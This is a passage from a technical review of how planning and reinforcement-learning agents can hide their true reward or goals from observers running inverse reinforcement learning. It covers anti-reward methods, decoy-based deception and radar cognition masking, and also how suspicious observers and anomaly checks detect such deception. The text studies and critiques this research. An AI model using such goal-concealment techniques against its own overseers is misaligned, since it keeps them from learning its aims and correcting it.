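The reward threshold works as it does in MEIR and is the method's only formal guarantee. Chirra and colleagues argue that the anti-reward makes some poor routes look valuable, so the agent's behaviour no longer reflects how the true reward ranks policies. But they don't prove a limit on what an observer can still learn.

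The threshold also limits concealment, because an observer who copies the agent's policy earns at least E_min under the true reward without inferring anything. For example, poachers who go wherever the ranger goes will find animals at least as often as the threshold requires the ranger to find them.

### Balancing reward and anti-reward

A price λ on the threshold turns the problem into an ordinary one, in which the agent maximises

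λ × reward + anti-reward

At λ = 0 the agent pursues only the anti-reward, and as λ grows it approaches the optimal policy. To find the right λ without a model of the environment, Chirra and colleagues use a primal-dual loop:

1. start with any λ that isn't negative,
2. train the best policy for λ × reward + anti-reward,
3. measure how much true reward that policy earns,
4. raise λ if the policy earns less than E_min and lower it if it earns more, in proportion to the gap, and return to step 2.

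In a large environment, the designer can train for only a few steps between changes to λ. In a small one, binary search is faster, because the true reward never falls as λ rises. (The printed version of the search continues while the gap is smaller than the tolerance. It should continue while the gap is larger.)

Chirra and colleagues say that the right λ determines the policy uniquely. This is true of MEIR, because its entropy term is strictly concave, but not of a linear problem like this one. Suppose the ranger can walk straight to the north-west waterhole for a reward of 8.1, or go past the dry one first for a reward of 6.56. The anti-reward is 1 for the detour and 0 for the direct route, and the reward threshold is 7. If λ is below 0.65, the ranger always takes the detour and earns too little. Above 0.65, the ranger always takes the direct route and conceals nothing. The best solution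 is to take the direct route on 29 per cent of trips, but the loop would keep switching between the two routes, so a designer would have to mix the policies from successive rounds.

### Two ways to build an anti-reward

One method uses occupancy measures because IRL algorithms try to match them. It starts with the occupancy measure of a random policy and sets a high anti-reward for moves that this policy makes more often than the optimal policy. It then computes the best policy for that anti-reward and repeats the process with the new policy's occupancy measure. In one version, the anti-reward is the ratio of the two measures, so a move with an occupancy of 0.3 under the current policy and 0.1 under the optimal one gets an anti-reward of 3.

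Other versions measure the distance between the two policies differently. Chirra and colleagues tried eight measures, and a different one hid the reward best in each of three environments. In random MDPs, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 depending on the measure. A designer would have to try several measures and attack each resulting policy with IRL. The printed formula for total variation, one of the eight, has the wrong sign and would reward the agent for behaving optimally.

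The other, simpler method sets the anti-reward for an action to −log π*(a|s), where π* is a nearly optimal policy. The agent therefore earns more for actions that policy is less likely to take. Chirra and colleagues derive this by maximising the divergence between the journeys the agent makes and those an optimal agent would make. Their example has three destinations with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A nearly optimal policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, which gives anti-rewards of 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15.

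Each extra unit of reward in this example lowers the anti-reward by exactly 2, and the same pattern holds for longer journeys. To give every action some probability, Chirra and colleagues suggest taking π* from maximum entropy reinforcement learning. If that policy puts a weight c on reward relative to entropy, then

−log π*(a|s) = −c × r(s, a) + V(s) − γV(s′)

where V is the smoothed value of a state and V(s′) is averaged over the possible next states. The two V terms are potential shaping, so they cancel over a journey. Apart from a constant, the total anti-reward is −c times the true reward.

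The objective therefore rewards the agent only for collecting as little reward as the threshold allows. All policies that collect exactly the threshold amount, including MEIR's, score equally well. With daily waterhole rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a threshold of 0.58, the leaky MEIR policy from the earlier example scores the same as visiting the first waterhole 58 per cent of the time and the third 42 per cent, even though the second policy would make the middle waterhole look worthless.

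The observer's inference must then depend on which of these policies the algorithm happens to find. Short episodes and errors in the Q-values may also break the tie. The original derivation had another term that favoured less random policies, which would have ruled out MEIR's. Chirra and colleagues dropped it, arguing that an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Keeping the term would make the goal clearer but the problem harder to solve.

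### How well Max Misinformation hides the reward

Chirra and colleagues tested both kinds of anti-reward and noisy Q-learning against an observer who knew the agent's exact occupancy measure and used maximum causal entropy IRL. The table gives the average correlation between the recovered and true rewards.

| Environment | Anti-reward from −log π* | Anti-reward from occupancy | Noisy Q-learning |
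|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Random MDPs | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The −log π* version did slightly better than noise on the two grids and about the same in random MDPs. The results average only five random seeds, so gaps of 0.06 are weak evidence of a difference. The occupancy version leaked more than noise in every environment. A stronger reason to prefer Max Misinformation to noise is that it keeps MEIR's reward threshold.

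An average correlation near zero could come from a mixture of strongly positive and strongly negative results, and a strongly negative result would reveal just as much to an observer who guessed that the sign was reversed. The EPIC distances make such a mixture unlikely to be the main explanation. They averaged 0.69 in Four Rooms and 0.72 in Frozen Lake, close to the 0.71 expected of unrelated rewards, whereas a mixture of extremes would have lowered the average.

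The advantage over MEIR is much larger. In a separate comparison, the −log π* version had a correlation of 0.05 in the smaller Four Rooms, against 0.77 for MEIR, and 0.17 in the smaller Frozen Lake, against 0.90. In random MDPs its correlation was 0.58, well below MEIR's 0.98 but almost twice the table's figure for the same method. The two comparisons may have used different thresholds, but either way the amount of leakage depends heavily on the set-up.

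Max Misinformation also makes the agent predictable, because its policies are usually deterministic. Poachers might be wrong about where the animals are and still know exactly where the ranger will be tomorrow. Chirra and colleagues offer two remedies:

- The agent can draw one of several deceptive policies at random before each journey. Each policy meets the threshold, so the mixture does too, but the designer has to run the whole algorithm once per policy.
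- The agent can choose among actions at random, favouring those with higher Q-values. This needs only one run, but the agent may fall below the threshold.

In their tests, both remedies hid the reward about as well as the original method. It also reportedly held up against two simple attacks by observers who expected deception.

### Diversionary, targeted and equivocal deception

An anti-reward pushes the agent away from its optimal behaviour but doesn't specify what the observer should believe instead. Kim and colleagues let the designer choose the effect on the observer's beliefs. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about which states are the goals, targeted deception leads to a particular wrong conclusion, and equivocal deception makes a false set of goals look as likely as the real one.

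All three methods choose an occupancy measure x directly, and require the agent to visit the real goals a minimum amount. An honest agent would maximise its expected reward, Σ r × x, and its best occupancy measure is x*. A deceptive agent maximises the same sum with one more term:

- Diversionary: + β Σ (x − x*)²
- Targeted: − β Σ (x − x_target)²
- Equivocal: − β (visits to real goals − visits to decoys)²

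Here β sets the strength of the deception, and x_target is an occupancy measure that would point to the false goals.

Suppose the ranger visits one waterhole a day, for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, with no minimum number of visits and β = 1. Honest behaviour earns 1 a day. Diversionary deception always sends the ranger to the second waterhole, which earns 0.50. Always visiting the third would look just as different from honest behaviour but earn nothing. If the second waterhole is the target, targeted deception sends the ranger there on 87.5 per cent of days and to the first on the rest, for an average of 0.56. If the second is the decoy, equivocal deception sends the ranger to the first on 56 per cent of days and to the second on 44 per cent, for an average of 0.78.

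The example shows a drawback of diversionary deception. The false target that gives up the least reward is often the second-best place, which may be the ranger's next priority to protect.

It also starts abruptly as β increases. A small departure from x* earns almost no bonus, because the bonus grows with the square of the departure, while the lost reward grows in proportion to it. The ranger stays completely honest when β is below 0.25, but never visits the best waterhole when β is above 0.25. An algorithm that improves the honest policy in small steps could get stuck there. Targeted and equivocal deception don't have this problem, since standard methods for convex quadratic problems find their best solutions efficiently.

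### Bounding the lost reward

The bounds all rest on one observation: the honest policy is always available, so a deceptive policy must do at least as well on the combined objective. For diversionary deception, the honest policy gets no bonus, so the deceptive policy can't lose more reward than its bonus is worth. This leads to

lost reward ≤ β × (Σ x*² + 1 / (1 − γ)²)

For equivocal deception, the loss can't exceed the penalty that the honest policy would have paid:

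lost reward ≤ β × (honest visits to real goals − honest visits to decoys)²

An agent that already visits both equally often loses nothing. The bound for targeted deception is longer:

lost reward ≤ β × [Σ x*² − 2 Σ x_target × x* − 1 / (N(1 − γ)²) + 2 max x_target / (1 − γ)]

where N is the number of state-action pairs. The same reasoning gives a simpler limit, β Σ (x* − x_target)², which is never looser if the agent could actually achieve the target occupancy measure. Dividing any of these by the honest agent's reward gives the loss as a fraction.

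### The network-defence test

Kim and colleagues simulated a network of five machines, some real and some decoys. Each machine is normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and at each step the defender can wait, defend it or reset it. An adversary records 500 runs of 500 steps, infers a reward function, and attacks the machine that seems to matter most.

The experiments used three IRL algorithms: apprenticeship learning, maximum entropy IRL, and a deep version that represents the reward with a neural network. With enough deception, the average estimates from all three pointed to a decoy under the diversionary and targeted methods. Under the equivocal method, the average estimates for the real machine and the decoy were about equal, though those from the first two algorithms fluctuated somewhat.

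The table shows how often an adversary using the deep version attacked the real machine in 100 runs with one real machine and four decoys.

| Method | No deception | At the chosen β | At higher β | Reward kept at the chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary (β = 0.4) | 100 | 0 | 0 to 42 | 98.04% |
| Targeted (β = 0.02) | 99 | 0 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal (β = 50) | 99 | 36 | 19 to 58 | 99.99% |

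In a second scenario for each method, with two real machines or two target decoys, the agents kept between 99.07 and 99.98 per cent of the reward.

Targeted deception was the most reliable, because the adversary attacked the chosen decoy every time. Diversionary deception had no effect up to β = 0.3, worked perfectly at 0.4, and then became erratic. At β = 0.9 the adversary found the real machine 42 times out of 100, twice as often as it would have by guessing. A nominally more deceptive setting can therefore give less protection, so a designer has to test the chosen value of β.

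How much the bounds help with this choice depends on the type of deception. In the second scenario, they guarantee 97.6 per cent of the reward for targeted deception at β = 0.02 and 95.8 per cent for equivocal deception at β = 50. For diversionary deception at β = 0.4, they guarantee only 67 per cent, although the agents kept 99.07 per cent. A designer who required a guarantee of 80 per cent would have to stop at β = 0.243, before the deception fully worked.

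### Why deception cost so little

The defender could run the decoys badly and still keep most of its reward. Kim and colleagues set each decoy's reward to 1 per cent of a real machine's, since decoys exist only to mislead. A real machine that stays normal earns 10 per step and four decoys together earn 0.4, so with one real machine the decoys contribute less than 4 per cent of the total. With two real machines and three decoys, their share is 1.5 per cent. The diversionary losses of 1.96 and 0.93 per cent are smaller than these shares, so mismanaging the decoys could account for all of them.

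The percentages also depend on the baseline reward of 10 per step, which a machine earns whatever its condition. A real machine that is breached and then neglected still earns 6. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the defender's decisions, but it makes any loss a smaller share of the total.

The ranger has neither advantage. A ranger can be in only one place at a time, so any day spent making a decoy look important is spent away from the animals. In the waterhole example, even equivocal deception reduced the reward by 22 per cent. The 98 per cent result is good evidence that a system with spare parts to act as decoys can deceive without losing much reward, but we can infer little from it about a single agent that has to mislead with the same actions it uses to earn its reward.

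### Choices that barely fit the true utility

The third design hides the true utility among the possible explanations of the behaviour. It takes its name from *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), whose main application is a cognitive radar that adapts its signals to maximise a utility function. A hostile target can manoeuvre in different ways, watch how the radar responds, and try to infer that function. If the target succeeds, it can predict what the radar will do and jam it.

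The observer's method comes from economics. On each occasion k, the agent faces known prices and a budget, and makes a choice. Afriat's theorem says that some sensible utility function explains all the choices if and only if there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ that satisfy

φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k × (cost of choice s at prices k − cost of choice k at prices k)

for every pair of occasions. Here φ_k is the utility of choice k, and λ_k is the value of a little more budget on that occasion. The feasibility margin measures how far the true utility is from failing this test.

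Suppose a ranger has a daily budget of 1 to spend on two waterholes. On Monday, an hour at the western one costs 0.5 and an hour at the eastern one costs 1. On Tuesday the prices swap. The ranger's utility is √(hours west × hours east), so the best choice is one hour at the cheaper waterhole and half an hour at the other. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's choice would have cost 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.25, which is 0.25 over budget. The two choices have the same utility, so if λ = 1, the margin is 0.25.

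To hide the utility, the ranger picks a masking coefficient η between 0 and 1 and reduces the margin to (1 − η) times its original value, while losing as little utility as possible. The table shows the results if the ranger treats both days alike and λ stays at 1.

| η | Hours at cheaper waterhole | Hours at dearer waterhole | Margin | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
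| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.7% |

At η = 1, the ranger ignores the prices and spends 40 minutes at each waterhole on both days. The poachers might conclude that the ranger insists on equal time whatever the prices, when a ranger maximising the true utility would spend more time at the cheaper waterhole.

Halving the margin reduces utility by only a quarter as much as removing it. Small moves away from the best choice barely reduce utility, but they shrink the margin steadily. This helps explain the finding in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), by the same three authors, that small sacrifices in performance can largely mask a radar's strategy.

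That paper's text says that smaller values of η give more masking, which is backwards. Its formula agrees with *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, where η = 1 gives the most masking. The papers also measure the margin differently. One formula uses the inequality with the least slack and another uses the one with the most, which can give different answers when there are more than two choices. Shrinking the largest margin is much more demanding, because the inequality for every pair of choices then has to be close to failing. In either case the problem isn't convex, so an algorithm may find only a local optimum.

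An earlier version, *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), set the margin as an absolute number, ε. In its simulations with 50 probes, one utility function needed changes about a tenth as large as another's for the same ε. Doubling a utility doubles its margin without changing the agent's preferences, so the same ε can mean strong masking for one utility and almost none for another. The coefficient η avoids this by measuring the reduction as a proportion.

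### Hiding a budget, and coping with noise

Pattanayak and colleagues also study the reverse problem, in which the adversary knows the utility, because its own actions determine it, and wants to learn the radar's limits. The radar hides them by slightly violating its own budget. In a simulation with 100 probes, the necessary violation grew as η rose from 0.05 to 0.95. The simulation measures how far the radar must violate its budget, but not how wrong the adversary's estimate becomes, so it is weaker evidence of concealment than the attacks that Kim and colleagues ran.

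They also bound the probability that masking fails when the radar has only a noisy estimate of the utility. The bound falls exponentially with the number of probes, but it rises towards 1 as the noise approaches zero, so it guarantees nothing in what should be the easiest case.

When the adversary's measurements are noisy, even an honest radar may seem to break Afriat's inequalities. The adversary therefore uses a statistical test that wrongly rejects an honest radar at most, say, 5 per cent of the time. Pattanayak and colleagues have the radar choose responses that make a wrong rejection as likely as possible while limiting the loss in performance. When the test rejects the radar, the adversary concludes that the radar isn't maximising anything.

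These methods require the radar to know which inference algorithm the adversary runs. Max Misinformation and the methods of Kim and colleagues need less information, because they change the occupancy measure that many IRL algorithms rely on. Pattanayak and colleagues also assume that the adversary doesn't know the radar can mask its strategy, and leave adversaries who do know to future work.

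## What changes when the observer models the agent as deceptive

An aware observer can infer a reward with the same rule as a naive one:

P(r | action) ∝ P(action | r) × P(r)

The naive and aware observers calculate the likelihood, P(action | r), differently. The naive observer assumes that an agent with reward r pursues it openly, while the aware observer assumes that the agent also tries to hide that r is its true reward. A detour towards a decoy is unlikely under the first assumption and likely under the second, so the two observers can draw opposite conclusions from it.

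A naive observer interprets moves by a fixed rule, which the agent can plan around, as Ornik and Topcu's robbers do. But an aware observer's beliefs depend on the agent's policy, so if it learns that the designer has changed the policy, it will interpret the same moves differently. *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (2025) objects to models in which the deceiver knows how the observer reasons, and treats the problem as a game instead. The standard solution is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with the strategies both sides use.

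### Partial suspicion

The observer usually doesn't know whether the agent is hiding anything, so it can average the honest and deceptive likelihoods, weighted by the probability s that the agent is deceptive.

Suppose only one of two waterholes, A and B, has water, and the poachers start out undecided. They see only which way the ranger sets off. An honest ranger sets off towards the water with probability 0.9. A deceptive one sets off towards the dry waterhole with probability 0.7. If the ranger heads for B, the likelihoods are

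- water at A: (1 − s) × 0.1 + s × 0.7
- water at B: (1 − s) × 0.9 + s × 0.3

These add up to one, so with equal priors the first is also the probability that the water is at A.

| Suspicion, s | Probability that the water is at A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 |

Poachers who assign a probability of one half to deception still lean towards B, but much less than naive poachers would. At two thirds, they learn nothing from the move. Poachers who are certain of deception go to A.

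A deceptive ranger who knew the poachers' level of suspicion, s, could choose how often to head the wrong way. To leave them at 50:50 about where the water is, the ranger would have to do so 90 per cent of the time if s is one half, 70 per cent if it is two thirds, and 50 per cent if they are certain the ranger is deceptive. In that last case, that frequency hides the water best, and heading the wrong way more often would help the poachers find it.

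These poachers can't learn anything about the ranger's honesty from a single move, because they don't know where the water is and both kinds of ranger are equally likely to head for B. They can learn from repeated moves. Suppose their suspicion starts at s = 0.5 and they watch for two days, with the water in the same place and the ranger choosing independently each day. An honest ranger heads for different waterholes on the two days 18 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one 42 per cent, so seeing the ranger switch raises their suspicion to 0.7. Over many days, an honest ranger heads for B on 90 per cent of days if the water is there, while a deceptive ranger heads for B on 70 per cent of days if the water is at A, so the poachers can eventually tell them apart.

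The deceptive ranger can prevent this by heading the wrong way exactly as often as an honest ranger heads the right way. The record then looks just like that of an honest ranger with water at the other site. If it points to B, the probability that the poachers give to A settles at the probability they first gave to the ranger being deceptive, however long they watch. Such close imitation greatly hurts the ranger's performance. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates an observer who knows what form the deception might take and keeps comparing how well honesty and deception explain the record. In these simulations, stronger deception hurts the agent's performance more and is easier to detect.

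### Rules that an observer can run backwards

Suppose a ranger visits one of three sites each day, worth 10, 3 and 2. The poachers know the three values but not which site has which. The ranger visits the best site on 45 per cent of days and the worst on 55 per cent, for an average reward of 5.6 a day. Naive poachers, who assume that more visits mean more reward, conclude that the worst site is the best.

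Poachers who know the rule can work out what each site is worth. The site the ranger never visits is worth 3, and of the other two, the one visited less often is worth 10. The only obstacle is that the ranger visits those two at similar rates, 45 and 55 per cent, so the poachers need about 270 recorded visits for a 95 per cent chance of telling them apart.

A ranger who visits all three sites equally earns 5.0 and reveals nothing, even to poachers who know the rule, because the ranger would do the same wherever the best site was. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a planner secure if it produces the same observations whichever goal it pursues, and point out that deceptive planning doesn't meet this standard.

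Full security can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. If the ranger's choices don't depend on which site is best, the ranger earns 5.0 on average over all possible arrangements of the three values, the same as a ranger who knew nothing about the sites. Security takes nothing away from the reward only where the candidate reward functions favour the same action, as they do for the first two moves of the route north, north, west.

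Some schemes fall between these extremes. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) compute k-ambiguous plans, which reach the true goal while producing observations that fit at least k candidate goals. Their observer knows the candidates and the agent's possible actions but has limited sensors. In one example, the sensors show that a robot has picked up a block and whether the block came from the table, but not which block. The observer receives the whole record after the robot has finished.

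Fitting k goals isn't enough if the observer has the planning program. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), an adversary can run the program with each candidate as the true goal and see which run reproduces the observations. The remedy it describes has three steps:

1. choose a stand-in for the true goal at random,
2. run the program as if the stand-in were the true goal, and keep the observations that this plan would produce,
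3. find a plan that reaches the real goal and produces the same observations.

If the goals are independent, the adversary's chance of identifying the real one is then at most 1/k, even if the adversary knows about the random choice. This holds only if the adversary's sensors are limited, because poachers who can see every step will also see where the trip ends.

A similar idea works for the three sites. The ranger picks one of the two poorer sites at random, keeps it as a permanent decoy, and visits it and the best site equally often. The secret is now in the random choice and no longer in the rule. (If the ranger picked a new decoy every day, the best site would be the only one visited on half the days.)

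| Ranger's rule | Average reward | What naive poachers conclude | What poachers who know the rule learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best site | 10 | The best site | The best site |
| Best site 45%, worst site 55% | 5.6 | The worst site is best | The value of every site |
| Best site and a fixed random decoy, half each | 6.25 | Two sites tie for best | The best site is one of two |
| All sites equally | 5.0 | All three tie | Nothing |

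The random decoy earns more reward than the 45:55 rule and also hides the best site better from poachers who know the rule. The 45:55 rule is better only if the poachers are naive and the ranger wants to send them to the wrong place.

### Which earlier methods could an observer decode?

An observer who knows a method can try the same attack on it. We can infer from each method's design how well it would resist, but these inferences are not reported results.

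Max Misinformation looks vulnerable if the list of candidates is short. It computes its anti-reward from a nearly optimal policy for the true reward, so an observer who knows the threshold can repeat the computation for every candidate. With the three sites and a threshold of 5.6, the 45:55 rule is one solution, but many other mixtures also earn 5.6, and the observer can't predict which one the algorithm will find. The observer can still check which arrangement of the values makes the recorded visits earn exactly 5.6, and that almost always identifies the best site. If every reward function is possible, the search is much larger, and many rewards may lead to the same behaviour.

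Diversionary deception also depends on the true optimum, but the observer may recover only part of the secret. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, it always sends the ranger to the second-best waterhole. An observer who knows this can tell that the waterhole isn't the best, but not which of the other two is.

In targeted deception, the designer can choose the target without using the true reward, so the target need not reveal anything about that reward. In the example, however, the ranger's remaining visits all go to the best waterhole, so an observer who knows the target can identify it by ignoring visits to the target.

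Equivocal deception comes closest to the random decoy. The ranger in the example still visits the best waterhole more often than the decoy, but the gap narrows as deception gets stronger. At β = 10, the ranger visits the best waterhole on 50.6 per cent of days and the decoy on 49.4 per cent. If the designer picked the decoy at random, an observer would then need to see thousands of visits to tell the best waterhole from the decoy.

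Differential privacy already accounts for an observer who models the agent as deceptive. Its limits apply to the distribution of outputs, so they hold even if the observer knows exactly how the algorithm adds noise.

### The buyer and the seller

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate what happens when both sides take the other's reasoning into account. A buyer and a seller play a game with three stages:

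1. The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at one end and an orange at the other, walks to one of them and eats it. The buyer gains the value of the fruit minus the distance walked.
2. The seller, who knows the distances and sees the choice but doesn't know the buyer's preferences, sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer buys one fruit and gains its value minus its price. The seller earns the price.

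The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices. A buyer who values an apple at 6 must value an orange at 4, so the secret is a single number.

The players differ in their level of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Each player assumes the other is exactly one level below.

| Player | Model of the other player | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
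| Buyer, level −1 | None | Takes the better option at each stage |
| Seller, level 0 | Buyer at level −1 | Infers preferences from the choice |
| Buyer, level 1 | Seller at level 0 | Chooses a fruit partly to influence prices |
| Seller, level 2 | Buyer at level 1 | Allows for that influence |
| Buyer, level 3 | Seller at level 2 | Looks for whatever deception remains |

Every buyer wants the highest total reward from the two fruits. Alon and colleagues give the buyers no anti-reward or other bonus for deception, so deceiving benefits a buyer only if it increases that total.

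The buyer at level −1 chooses the apple with probability

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β × (value of apple − distance to apple)))

where β sets how reliably the buyer takes the better option. (The paper's formula treats β as an inverse temperature, but a caption calls it a temperature and sets it to 0.5. Only the second reading fits the statement that a buyer who values the apple at 6 almost always takes it from 5 steps away.)

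The level-0 seller performs Bayesian IRL. It starts by treating every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely, multiplies this prior by the probability above, and sets the prices with the highest expected revenue. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller infers that the buyer values the apple at about 8 or more and charges slightly less than 8.

### How the signals change at higher levels

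A level-1 buyer can work out how the seller will set prices before choosing a fruit. Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and worth 1 to the buyer, and the orange is 8 steps away and worth 9. An honest buyer takes the orange and gains 1. The seller then prices the orange at just under 8, so the buyer gains about 1 more, for a total of about 2. A buyer who takes the apple loses 1. But if the seller responds by pricing both fruits at 5, the buyer gains 4 by buying the orange, for a total of 3.

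In the simulations, level-1 buyers take a very close apple whatever their preferences, but are less willing to take a distant one. When the apple is at a distance of 7, they are more likely than not to take it only if they value it at about 7.5 or more, so the seller underestimates how much they like apples and charges less. When the fruits are equally far away and buyers value the apple at about 6, they are about equally likely to take either fruit, whereas the level-0 seller expects them to take the apple almost every time.

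The level-2 seller calculates in the same way as the level-0 seller, but uses the level-1 buyer's choice probabilities as the likelihood. When the buyer takes a very close apple, this seller learns nothing and prices the fruits equally. When the apple is farther away, bluffing takes more effort, so the seller charges more for the apple, but the price rises more slowly than the distance.

Some choices remain strong evidence even when the observer is suspicious. If the buyer takes the more distant fruit, the level-2 seller treats this as very strong evidence that the buyer prefers it, because a level-1 buyer would have bluffed by taking the nearer fruit unless they strongly preferred the distant one.

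Alon and colleagues measure what the choice reveals using mutual information, the average number of bits that the choice gives about the preferences. A choice between two fruits can give at most 1 bit. A level −1 buyer who never made mistakes would give the full bit when the fruits are equally far away, because half of all possible preferences would lead to each choice. With the apple only 1 step away, nine tenths of possible preferences would lead to the apple, and the choice would give 0.47 bits. If a buyer takes the near apple whatever their preferences, the choice gives 0 bits.

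The simulated buyers make some mistakes, but they follow this pattern. Level −1 buyers' choices are most informative when the distances are about equal. Level 1 buyers reveal much less, particularly when one fruit is close.

The level-0 seller updates its beliefs after every choice, wherever the fruits are. The level-2 seller updates less, and not at all when one fruit is very close, even if the choice agrees with what it already believed.

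When a level-1 buyer bluffs completely, buyers with different preferences all make the same choice. The level-2 seller knows exactly how the buyer chooses, so it avoids a false belief, but it can't learn the buyer's preferences from that choice. Where the buyer's choice still depends on preference, the seller can correct for the deception.

Level-3 buyers have little room to deceive the level-2 seller. They mostly behave like level-1 buyers, because otherwise the seller would charge too much for the fruit they prefer. They deceive slightly more when the fruits are about equally far away. In some cases they reveal a little less about their preferences than level-1 buyers do, but the level-2 seller still models them much more accurately than the level-0 seller models level-1 buyers. Alon and colleagues suggest that in settings like this, the benefit of reasoning more deeply levels off.

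This is good evidence that deception and scepticism can both arise from ordinary reward-seeking, and the game is simple enough to show why. It is weaker evidence of how much an observer who expects deception could infer from a long record of behaviour, because the seller sees one choice and has one number to infer. The seller also knows how reliably the buyer chooses and exactly how deeply the buyer reasons, and few real observers would know either. Deeper reasoning soon becomes impractical because the computation grows exponentially with the level. Alon and colleagues cite estimates that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average.

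### The cost of suspecting honest agents

An observer who expects deception will misjudge agents who aren't hiding anything. In the example with two waterholes, naive poachers go wherever the ranger heads and find water 90 per cent of the time if the ranger is honest, but only 30 per cent if the ranger is deceptive. Poachers who assume every ranger is deceptive go to the other waterhole, and find water 10 per cent of the time if the ranger is honest and 70 per cent if the ranger is deceptive. Their strategy works better than the naive one only when more than two thirds of rangers are deceptive.

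The loss can be larger when the observer's suspicion affects how the other side behaves. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

The simplest senders, at level −1, are either random or threshold senders. A random sender picks offers at random and ignores the response. A threshold sender starts near zero, offers more after each refusal, and stops when it reaches the least it is willing to keep. The receiver does best against a threshold sender by refusing until the offers stop rising. Refusing a random sender does not affect its later offers, so the receiver should accept anything above its own minimum. A level-0 receiver works out which sender it faces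 and responds accordingly.

A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer of between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would almost never do, and then makes low offers from then on. The level-0 receiver never detects the deception, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of identical low offers as any other sequence. A level-2 receiver does detect it, and gets a better share by refusing low offers to make the sender think it has a high minimum.

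The level-2 receiver does badly against the simple senders. It needs about five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level-0 receiver, because apparent randomness might be a trick. It loses more against threshold senders. Their low opening offers don't fit its model of a level-1 sender pretending to be random, so it concludes that they really are random and accepts most of their offers. Threshold senders raise their offers only after a refusal, so the offers stay low and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake.

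The mistake arises because the receiver's model leaves out threshold senders. A partly suspicious receiver would still consider them. Alon and colleagues suggest a receiver that spreads its belief over all the lower levels, which takes more computation, or one that reasons less deeply once its partner appears harmless.

Noise can also make an observer less suspicious. In the main simulations, players almost always take the action they consider best. When Alon and colleagues make everyone's choices much noisier, the level-2 receiver mistakes a random sender for a well-meaning level-1 sender who makes errors, and no longer suspects deception. An observer who allows for ordinary mistakes is therefore less likely to raise a false alarm, but may also dismiss real deception as error.

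### Noticing deception without understanding it

An observer can use the concealing policy as a likelihood only if it can model that policy. In these hierarchies, a player can't model anyone who reasons more deeply than it does, so a deceiver one level higher always has an advantage. But the victim may still notice that something is wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, give the level-0 receiver in the ultimatum game two checks to run after each round, for every type of sender it knows:

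- Typical behaviour: the receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses each one with gzip, a standard file-compression program. If the real sequence compresses unusually well or badly, it fails.
- Expected reward: the receiver simulates how much it should have earned from that type by now. If its real earnings are unusually high or low, the type fails.

A sender that repeats the same low offer while pretending to be random soon fails both tests. Its offers compress too well for a random sequence, and the receiver earns less than it would from a random sender.

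A type that fails a check once stays excluded. When no types are left, the receiver concludes that it faces someone outside its model and refuses every offer for the rest of the game. Refusing hurts the receiver too, but it makes the threat of retaliation credible. A deeper reasoner can predict exactly when the receiver will retaliate, so it has a reason to avoid triggering the checks. In a zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues have the victim assume the worst about its opponent and choose the action that limits the damage.

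Without the checks, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected. With the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent at one setting. The senders still pretended to be random, but they gained less from it because they had to vary their offers and give away enough to keep the receiver's earnings plausible.

A more equal split isn't always better for the receiver, since both sides lose the remaining rounds once the receiver retaliates. Against a sender with a low threshold, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with no checks. The best setting also depends on the type of sender.

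False alarms are a serious problem. The reward check passes only totals between two percentiles of the simulated ones, ω and 1 − ω. At ω = 0.3, a value used in the main results, this is the middle 40 per cent. A truly random sender would therefore fail in any given round 60 per cent of the time, and one failure is enough to exclude it. In the simulations, strict settings did lead the receiver to retaliate against random senders, who don't respond to threats, so it lost their offers and gained nothing. (One passage describes a small ω as the strict setting, but the algorithm works the other way round.)

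Neither these checks nor Masters and Sardina's rule for irrational behaviour would flag a ranger who goes north, north, west, because an honest ranger might take the same route.

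## Tests against suspicious people, aware algorithms and observers who learn

An observer who suspects deception can best correct for it by modelling the policy used to hide the reward function. Experimenters have usually given observers something weaker, such as a warning, a rule of thumb for discounting decoys, or a record of where earlier journeys ended. A method that deceives a weak observer may fail against a strong one, so how much the results below show depends on how capable the observers were.

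### People who expect a trick

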